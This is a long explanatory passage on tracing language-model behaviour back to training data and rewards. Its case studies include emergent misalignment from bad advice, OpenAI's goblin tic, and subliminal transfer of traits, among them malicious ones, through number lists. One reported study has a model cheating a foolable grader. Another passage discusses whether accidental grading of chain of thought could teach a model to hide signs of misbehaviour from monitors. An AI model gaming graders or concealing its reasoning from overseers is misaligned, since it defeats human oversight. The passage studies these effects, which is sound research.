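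For the revenge answer, the new scores favoured data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, then filtered the data and retrained. Filtering by concept influence changed the model's "evil" score more reliably than filtering by the standard formula on all four. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave a score of about 1 out of 100, while training on its most influential 10–20% gave about 10.

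This is an easier test than the one with uniformly bad career advice, because a method can do well just by separating the flawed half from the harmless half. Paulo and colleagues built a similar mixture of good and bad advice, and an ordinary harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly.

Concept influence takes about as long to compute as the standard formula. Kowal and colleagues showed mathematically that some much faster methods approximate it. The simplest measures how far the activations on a training example point along v, without any gradients. It was 20 times faster, and it worked well when the flawed examples resembled the behaviour, as bad medical advice resembles malice. It sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with wrong solutions. The model doesn't represent a faulty calculation as evil, even if training on it makes the model more evil.

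Gradients can connect data and behaviour that have little in common on the surface. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of the harmful answers that models gave after training on the insecure code. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example had a gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers than a secure example did 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance.

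The activation method, which needs the least compute, did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The full dataset did little harm, so this is better evidence that most of the data was unnecessary than that the method found the cause of a serious problem.

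Attribution methods often disagree about which training examples matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The methods used gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Scores agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but little between methods that used different kinds. So a list of the most influential examples depends partly on the method, and when two lists conflict, a retraining test is needed to find out whether either identifies causes.

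### Which words carry the effect

Attribution to whole examples can't distinguish what an answer says from how it says it. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored individual tokens in a dataset of bad medical advice. They used a Llama model with an adapter already trained on such advice, and gave each token a score

score = log-probability with the adapter − log-probability without it

A high score means fine-tuning made the token much more likely at that point in the answer. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. Few of these were medical terms, and many were words such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "just", which make the advice sound more certain than it should.

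The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model on the same text but left the highest-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss. The model still read these tokens as context but didn't learn to predict them. It gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after normal training and 8.0% when they left out a random 40% of tokens. In a small Qwen model, the rates were 0.1%, 4.5% and 6.4%, respectively.

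These effects are large, but the random control is weaker than it looks. The scores measure how much fine-tuning changed each token's probability, so leaving out the top tokens removes far more of the training signal than leaving out the same number at random. A model that learns less from bad advice should also become less misaligned, and the masked model did learn less. It predicted unseen bad advice much worse than the normally trained model did. Most of the difference was on overconfident words and other high-scoring tokens, and its predictions of medical terms were only slightly worse. That is some evidence for a more specific effect, but a fairer control would leave out random tokens that carry the same total loss.

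Masud and Parvez suggest that misalignment depends less on the flawed content than on how confidently the answers express it. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that influential examples tend to be overconfident. But rare words also get higher scores, and after the researchers allowed for this, the excess of overconfident words remained in Llama but largely disappeared in Qwen. They trained each model only once per condition and did not test the effect of the words directly. One direct test would be to rewrite the same bad advice in cautious language and train again.

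## Causes that no single example carries

Deleting influential examples or masking influential words only works if particular pieces of text cause the behaviour, and sometimes none do. Rewards can build up a habit that the model didn't learn from any document, and training on ten thousand lists of numbers can pass on a preference that appears in none of them. The order of training also matters, and a search through the text would miss its effect.

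### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's investigation, published in April 2026, traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a training reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level of use did not seem alarming at the time.

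GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and a second analysis traced most of it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. This alone doesn't show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy setting added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt these personalities.

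Staff then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison was within tasks, the difference can't come from creature words turning up in easier tasks. The words themselves may not have raised the scores, since a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. This makes little difference to what the model learns, because an update strengthens everything in a well-rated response, including words that didn't affect the rating.

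OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward did not explain the goblins that appeared without the prompt. Staff tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general style.

It also described a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as fine-tuning data, so a rewarded tic becomes an example to imitate. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and further searches found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the prompt.

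### What a retraining test would add

The evidence in this chain is correlational. Goblin mentions with and without the prompt would rise together if the habit transferred, but also if some other reward or dataset encouraged them everywhere. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from the goblins in its fine-tuning data, but their presence doesn't show how much of the habit came from them. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but because it made both changes together, their effects can't be separated.

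Retraining could separate direct transfer from the effect of the reused outputs. Starting from one checkpoint, OpenAI would repeat the reinforcement learning with and without the Nerdy reward, then fine-tune each model with and without the reused outputs that mention creatures. If models mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy prompt even without the reused outputs, but only when trained with the reward, direct transfer would be enough to explain those mentions.

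Smaller experiments have tested parts of the account. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the language model that judged responses during training. A bias towards certain words produced the expected pattern on both datasets. After a certain point, the biased judge's score kept climbing while an unbiased judge's score stalled or fell.

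Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether a model that learns to mention goblins under one prompt does so only under that prompt. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards, training small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. They trained some models with a persona in the system prompt, some without one, and some first without and then with one. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins after training, averaged over three personas.

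| Goblin training | With the persona's prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a persona, then with one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit appeared almost only with the persona unless the model had already learned it without one. In that case, training with the persona also raised mentions outside it, from 46.4% to 68.0%. A reward given only under the Nerdy prompt might therefore spread most easily in a model that already had some of the habit, such as one fine-tuned on an earlier model's outputs that mention goblins.

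Rewarded habits can also spread without such a first stage. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could fool. The model cheated in 49.8% of responses with the training prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat. The kind of transfer OpenAI inferred is therefore quite possible, but it doesn't always happen.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

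Someone who suspects goblins can search the training data for the word, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, that leaves no such word to find. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. A control student trained on lists from a teacher without the prompt.

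In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, training on the numbers made the student favor many of the animals more than the control did, but it favored elephants, dogs and tigers less. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly. The control mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that preferred Trump. Yet a simple classifier, given one of the teacher's lists and one control list, would tell which was which about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

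### Why the student moves towards the teacher

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its "number" output is u + v and its "owl" output is v. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to increase its owl output raises its v to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0, and it trains only to match the teacher's number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so one training step of suitable size raises each to 0.5. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, and its owl output has also risen to 0.5.

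The effect requires the student and teacher to start with the same weights. A student that started with u = 2 and v = 0 would have a number output of 2, so it would have to lower both weights by 0.5 to match the teacher, which would lower its owl output to −0.5.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the general argument. Let Δ be the teacher's weight difference from the shared start, and let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. For small changes,

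difference in outputs ≈ JΔ

student's first step ∝ JᵀJΔ

The step points towards the teacher if its dot product with Δ is positive. That product is Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², a squared length, so it cannot be negative, whatever the content of the outputs that the student copies. It is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect those outputs.

A student can move towards the teacher overall without acquiring a particular trait, because Δ includes everything that changed in the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the idealised case where the teacher learned the trait in a single gradient step, the student's first small step cannot raise the loss that taught the trait and will usually lower it. Real training takes many steps, and each later one starts from different weights. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved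 far from the shared starting weights.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed subliminal learning through a full training run. The small network had ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student correctly classified an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. At each step, the researchers compared the student's gradient with the one that would have taught it digits. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the positive overlap, accuracy fell to 10% while the student still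 matched the spare outputs about as well, which shows that the student had learned digits from a very weak overlap that persisted through training.

### No single list carries the trait

The derivation doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes only from a prompt, because its weights are the same as the student's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, much like steering. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Replacing the shifted part of the student's activations with the original model's removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent the same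 trait with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each number list by how much more likely it was under the biased prompt than under neutral prompts, then measured how far one update on that list moved the student towards the trait. The correlation between score and movement was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between the group's average score and the student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of that increase arises because averaging reduces noise. Still, small effects from many lists evidently add up, for harmful traits as well as harmless tastes. Students trained on number lists from a malicious teacher gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time, and a penalty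 on movement along the trait's direction lowered this to 6.5%.

Removing any one list would change almost nothing, so scores for individual examples are a poor guide. The effective test is to replace the whole set with lists from an unbiased teacher. An investigator would think of running this test only if they knew which model wrote the data and what state that model was in, and neither is visible in the numbers.

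Several limits make the effect less alarming. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open language models the effect depends on the adapter's rank and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also usually appears only when training and testing use the same system prompt. One rank-32 student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one. "Artifact" may be too strong, because Kitkana and Arora's digit network showed the effect without an adapter, but these results make it harder to predict when a model will pass on a trait.

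Evidence on ordinary prose is mixed. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether five traits pass through faithful paraphrases and found that two transferred strongly. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing a dataset, or shuffling its numbers, destroys the signal. Both could be true if a biased writer adds a signal when paraphrasing and another writer removes one. Repeated copying doesn't seem to strengthen a trait by itself. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits faded slowly in chains of models that each trained on the previous one's outputs.

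### Why rewards are harder to attribute

An investigator can remove an example from supervised training data without changing the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses it is trained on, so removing one changes the later ones.

The two-response model from the discussion of reward illustrates this. Suppose it starts with w = −3, so it gives response A only 4.7% of the time, and A earns a reward of 1. If it produces A, the update raises w to −2.05 and the probability of A to 11.4%. That one response has more than doubled the chance that the next will also be A. Deleting it from the log while keeping the later A's would understate its effect, because many of them might never have occurred without it. Rerunning the training without that response would account for this, but the model would also sample different responses by chance, so one rerun would be weak evidence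 of the response's effect.

The scoring can also make one response's effect depend on others. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and each attempt's score counts only relative to the others. If seven attempts score 5 and one scores 6, training pushes the model towards the best one and away from the rest. Without the attempt that scored 6, the other seven would be equal and the group would cause no change, so the effect can't be attributed to any one response.

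A more practical approach is to change the reward and train again. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a hidden preference. Their students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, which were scored by a judge with a preference for one animal. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. For comparison, a matching student trained with a judge that preferred a different animal. The judge's preference transferred reliably in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animals. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by several per cent. In two combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the scores on which the judges differed, and the transfer disappeared. The goblin investigation lacks this kind of evidence.

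### Dating a change

An investigator who can't identify a responsible example or reward can still find out when a behaviour appeared, if the developer has published intermediate checkpoints. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B to study how the model copies labels from its prompt. On prompts where no label was repeated, the model supplied a label 60% of the time after 315 billion tokens of training, but only 13% of the time after 839 billion. The change happened between those two checkpoints, a span of 524 billion tokens, which is too much text to search by hand.

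Establishing when a model already had a behavior can rule out later training stages as its origin. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Olmo 3 barely distinguished fabricated statistics from sound ones after supervised fine-tuning, and that this remained largely true through preference training and reinforcement learning. Those later stages did not remove the weakness, but they cannot have created it. The fine-tuning may not have created it either, since the base model could already have had it.

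Knowing when a model changed does not establish why, because several things usually change at once. On one test of in-context learning, the share of prompts on which OLMo 2 7B ranked the correct answer first rose from 53% to 64% within 5 billion tokens of entering a new training stage. But that stage brought different data as well as more training, and *From Copying to Composition* (2026) notes that the comparison cannot separate their effects. The released model is also an average of three runs on different data, so it does not lie on the path of any one of them, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) had to choose one of the three to represent the middle stage. A series of checkpoints is also only one training run, with each checkpoint dependent on the last, so *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) treats its results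 as descriptions of a path, not as independent tests.

A cause can also come well before its visible effect. Zhao and colleagues trained models to flatter users under particular personas. The flattery was 20.7 percentage points more common with the training persona than with other prompts. If the models had first been trained to mention goblins without a persona, the gap was only 7.4 points. In those models, the widespread flattery would first appear in checkpoints from the second stage, whose data taught flattery. But the earlier goblin training, which didn't teach flattery, helped determine how far it spread. Detecting that influence requires a comparison with a run that skipped the goblin training.

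Finding when a change appeared can also help explain it. In its study of OLMo 2, Goodfire used checkpoints to narrow the search to preference training before starting any retraining.

### A known update with an unknown effect

OpenAI has also faced the reverse problem of knowing about an unusual part of training and having to work out what it changed. A scan of past runs showed that some of the language models grading responses during reinforcement learning could also read the chain of thought. Developers monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and such grading might teach a model to leave those signs out.

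Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that a general score for how well the reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

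Redwood Research largely agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, but describes a case that these tests could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training responses. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of these, and the grader marked those responses down each time. That would be only 15 in every million training responses, but in a very large run it might be enough to teach the model not to mention the desire. The general score would hardly move. To detect the change, someone would have to count those mentions in models trained with and without the accidental grading.

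## What can be reconstructed without the training records

OpenAI could test the effect of the accidental grading by repeating a training run, because it had the checkpoints, the data and the graders. Most people who want to explain a model's behaviour have much less. The table shows how fully an investigator can answer each of the three questions at four levels of access.

| Access | What changed? | Which data or updates caused it? | Can anyone undo it? |
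|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with full logs | Yes, by model diffing, with checkpoints to date the change | Often, by attribution and then a retraining test | Yes, by restoring a checkpoint or retraining without the cause |
| Both versions of the weights | Yes, by model diffing | Only candidates, by searching for data that would have had a similar effect | Yes, by returning to the starting model or restoring some of its weights |
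| Final weights only | Partly, by behavioural tests and study of internal features, with no earlier model for comparison | Rarely, by extracting memorised passages or measuring sensitivity to candidate examples | Partly, by steering or further training, with no original to check against |
| Queries only | Partly, by behavioural tests | Rarely, by extracting memorised passages | No, though prompts and filters can mask the behaviour |

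An investigator who has only the final weights can measure how the model would respond to further training on an example. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from what the example contributed originally. Extraction needs only queries, and Lemley and Cooper note that it has worked on both commercial and open models. Some services also return the probabilities of possible next tokens. If they do so for both versions of a model, an outsider can compare the versions without their weights.

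### Finding text with the same effect

Fine-tuning data is often tiny compared with the model. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, while its fine-tuning examples may take up less than a gigabyte (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*). So the capacity limit that prevents a model from storing its whole pretraining corpus doesn't apply to its fine-tuning data.

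One method requires the weights of both the starting model and the trained one, as well as knowledge of the optimiser. It searches a large collection of public text for passages that would have moved the starting model towards the trained one. For classification tasks, the trained model first labels every passage. The method then computes each passage's gradient at several points on a straight line between the two sets of weights, using only the last layer to save computation. It picks passages one at a time so that training on them together would move the weights in the direction of the trained model.

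Choosing passages together matters because the best individual matches tend to resemble one another. Suppose training moved two weights by (1, 1). Two near-identical passages that each pull the weights by (3, 2) are each a better match for this direction than a third passage that pulls them by (1, 2). But combining the third passage with one of the other two gives a pull of (4, 4), which matches the direction exactly.

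The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Medium, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of each task. They selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000 and trained a new model on them. The table shows the new model's accuracy.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
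| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Some of the accuracy came from the labels, since random passages carried them too. Accuracy also depended on the pool of text being searched. When the researchers searched film reviews for a substitute for the news data, it was only 36%.

In a test on ordinary text prediction with Llama 3.2 3B, training on the selected passages gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random passages and 2.01 for the original data. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The selected passages reproduced much of the effect of the original data, but they hardly resembled it more than the random ones did, scoring 1.329 against 1.331 on a measure of distance from the original texts. The distances were so similar partly because the whole pool already resembled the original data.

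A substitute with the same effect can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about causes. In the toy model with one weight, the substitute data 5, 5, 7 and 7 give the same final weight, 6, as the original data 2, 4, 6 and 12. Removing the 12 from the original lowers the weight to 4, but removing any number from the substitute changes it by only 1/3. A substitute also can't show who wrote the original data or whether the developer had permission to use it. It can show that a certain kind of data would be enough to produce the behaviour, and anyone with the starting model can test that by fine-tuning.

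In Morris and colleagues' tests of the method, both accuracy and similarity to the original data improved as the share of real training examples in the pool rose.

### Estimating the mix of sources

An investigator may only need to know how much of each kind of data a model was trained on. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this using the model's weights before and after training, along with 2,500 labelled samples from the same sources as the training data.

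One method replaces real checkpoints with 15 points on a straight line between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. At each point, it measures how strongly a training step on each sample would push the model towards its fine-tuned weights, then averages the results by source. A small neural network converts these averages into estimates of each source's share of the training data. That network was trained and tested on 40 models per dataset, each fine-tuned on a known mixture.

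Estimates of each source's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. A simpler method, which counts how many samples from each source seem to have been in the training data, had average errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points, but was more accurate on two of the four datasets for each model. The sources were only categories within a dataset, such as news topics or star ratings. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line is a good approximation of the several training stages of a modern language model.

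### Recovering facts from output probabilities

Contrastive decoding diffing needs no weights, but it does need next-token probabilities from both versions. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, leave out the formatting that marks a conversation and start from an almost empty opening, such as "The" or nothing at all. They then generate text by scoring each possible next token:

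score = 2 × log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

This is the same kind of amplification that Goodfire used to bring out rare behaviours. Suppose one token has a probability of 20% after training and 2% before, while another has 30% in both models. The method squares each token's probability after training and divides by its probability before, which gives 2 for the first token and 0.3 for the second. The first token, originally the less likely of the two, becomes almost seven times as likely as the second. To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the trained model's top choice.

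The researchers tested this on the false-fact models from the study of activation differences, using five topics and four models of 1 to 32 billion weights. They generated 50 texts per model, had a language model summarise them, and graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the planted facts. The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models, while summaries based on activation differences averaged 2.4. On ten models fine-tuned for reasoning tasks, the method identified the subject every time, but for three of the datasets it missed that the training answers included written-out reasoning.

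The method also recovered a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to plant. She appeared in the output for all five topics, as a baking researcher in one and an expert on Roman concrete in another, because the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name. In four of the datasets, she appeared in 25–56% of the documents and 14–48% of the recovered texts. But in the baking dataset, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the recovered texts. The method can therefore show that something was probably in the data, but not how common it was.

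### Testing whether a document was in the training data

A membership test estimates whether a model trained on a particular document. A low loss on the document is weak evidence by itself, because some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest tests, corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the document and some without it. It then checks whether the target model's loss on the document is more typical of the first group or the second.

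In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run this test on a large scale. They measured success by the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training set, so guessing gives 50%. When each model saw its data once, as is common in pretraining, the figure never reached 70%, and for the largest model, with a billion weights, it was 55%. Repetition made documents easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the figure rose from 62% to 74% when they halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

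Even a fairly good test gives mostly false alarms when few of the candidate documents are in the training set. Suppose 1 in 100 candidates is in the training set, and the test flags 20% of those and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 candidates, it flags 20 training documents and 495 others, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that precision fell greatly under realistic conditions, but that the scores still help to rank candidates.

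Measuring how often a test gives false alarms is also hard, because it requires comparable models that did not train on the document. Outsiders can neither see the full training set nor afford to retrain a large model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that the usual tests are unsound as proof. It recommends data extraction, watermarks or planted strings called canaries instead. For example, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one and keep the rest private. A model that did not train on the published string would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability of all the strings.

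Testing a whole collection at once combines many weak signals, but requires a comparison set of similar texts that were certainly not in the training data. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences between the two sets cause many false positives. It is also unclear what counts as membership. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) points out that a model can complete a sentence it never trained on. The absence of an exact copy therefore doesn't rule out training on a close paraphrase. Even proof that a document was in the training data would not show that it caused any particular behaviour.

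### Storage, computation and hardware

Keeping the records needed for a full reconstruction takes a lot of storage. The main pretraining stage of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, used about 4 trillion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). The table shows how much storage a run of that size would require if it took a million steps of 4 million tokens each. To resume training exactly, a developer needs the weights and the optimiser's two running averages for each weight, here stored as 32-bit numbers.

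| Record for a 7-billion-weight model | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights at 16 bits | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 GB |
| One resumable checkpoint | 7 billion × 3 × 4 bytes | 84 GB |
| 386 resumable checkpoints, as many as *SwaFlow* released | 386 × 84 GB | 32 TB |
| A resumable checkpoint after every step | 1 million × 84 GB | 84,000 TB |

A developer can store a few hundred checkpoints, but storing one for every step would take too much space. A record of the data order is much smaller and lets the developer recreate the steps between checkpoints.

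Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as one pass of training. The usual estimate is 6 operations per weight per token, so 7 billion weights and 4 trillion tokens need about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 13 years, and 1,000 of them would take five days. Storing the results is harder, because the corpus has about 3.1 billion documents and one full gradient takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per number, for a total of about 43 billion GB. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers, as Morris and colleagues do, reduces the total to about 25 TB. A large developer could afford this calculation, but few outsiders could, and the results apply only to one version of the model.

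Outsiders may also lack the starting model, which the methods of Morris et al., Huang et al. and Brzozowski et al. all require in some form. Many developers publish a base model alongside the chat version, but often no intermediate versions. An investigator can then measure the combined effect of the later training stages but cannot separate the effect of each stage.

Even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact rerun, because of the rounding noise that Suliman and colleagues measured. In arithmetic rounded to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. Such differences can grow. In Lee and colleagues' pretraining run, the effect of a small disturbance grew by at least 0.4% per step. At that rate, an error of one part in 10 million would grow 10-million-fold in about 4,000 steps. A rerun can still show whether a behaviour tends to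 appear, but it may not reproduce a behaviour that depended on small accidents in the original run.

### Models released with their training records

Some developers release almost everything an investigator needs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a release with the data mixtures, settings, code and checkpoints from every major stage. *SwaFlow* adds the exact data order, and its corpus licence lets others redistribute the documents.

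With such a release, an outsider can run a retraining test on part of the training. They can resume from a checkpoint, leave out the suspected documents, and compare the result with a run that includes them. For a 7-billion-weight model, repeating 40 billion tokens would take about 1,200 processor-hours, or 1% of the full run, on the assumptions above. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates the responses it is trained on.

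OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the full training data of OLMo models for exact matches to their answers. It indexes 4.6 trillion tokens by sorting every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can then find a phrase in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the search range. The tool keeps the matches with the rarest wording and ranks the documents by word overlap with the whole conversation. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer, and the index needs 40 TB of fast disks.

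In one example, a model answered a competition math problem, and OLMoTrace found a calculation from the answer word for word in the fine-tuning data. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer. The search can also miss sources that differ slightly from the model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks long matches into short, common fragments, so the true source no longer ranks first.

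Fully open models are useful for studying how training works in general. In late 2025, *Olmo 3* reported that, on mathematics and coding, its 32-billion-parameter base model scored within a few points of strong models whose training data is undisclosed. But researchers cannot use the training records of open models to explain a behavior that appears only in a commercial model.

### What the EU requires developers to disclose

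The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Companies have to name large public datasets, describe their other sources, and state whether they used data from their own users. They also have to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

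The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

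These summaries are of little help with attribution. Developers don't have to identify individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of each type of data as one of three very broad ranges. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, gives only a lower limit for the amount of text. The AI Office does not check whether a company used a particular work. The template covers only the content of the data, so it would not reveal a reward like the one OpenAI blamed for the goblins, or the order of the training examples.

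A summary can still narrow a search. An investigator can look for candidate documents on the domains it lists, and may find actual training examples through the public datasets it names. Developers must also identify the models that generated their synthetic data, by name if those models are on the market. This information could alert an investigator to possible subliminal learning.

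## Removing the influence of particular data

People may ask a developer to remove their data from a model, or the developer may discover after training that some of the data is dangerous. Deleting the examples from storage keeps them out of future models, but *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out that it does not remove their influence on existing ones. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

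### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is exact if the resulting model follows the same probability distribution as a model trained without the data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) compares distributions instead of single models because two training runs on the same data can produce different weights.

In the toy model with one weight, exact unlearning takes one line. The weight is 6, the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12. To remove the 12, multiply the mean by the count to get the total, subtract 12, and divide by the new count:

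(4 × 6 − 12) / 3 = 4

This calculation requires the count of training numbers and the value of the removed one, and the weight contains neither. If the training numbers had been 5, 5, 7 and 7, the same calculation would also give 4, although there was no 12 to remove. The calculation also assumes that training had finished. After twenty steps the weight is 5.931 and the formula gives 3.908, but twenty steps without the 12 would have given 3.954.

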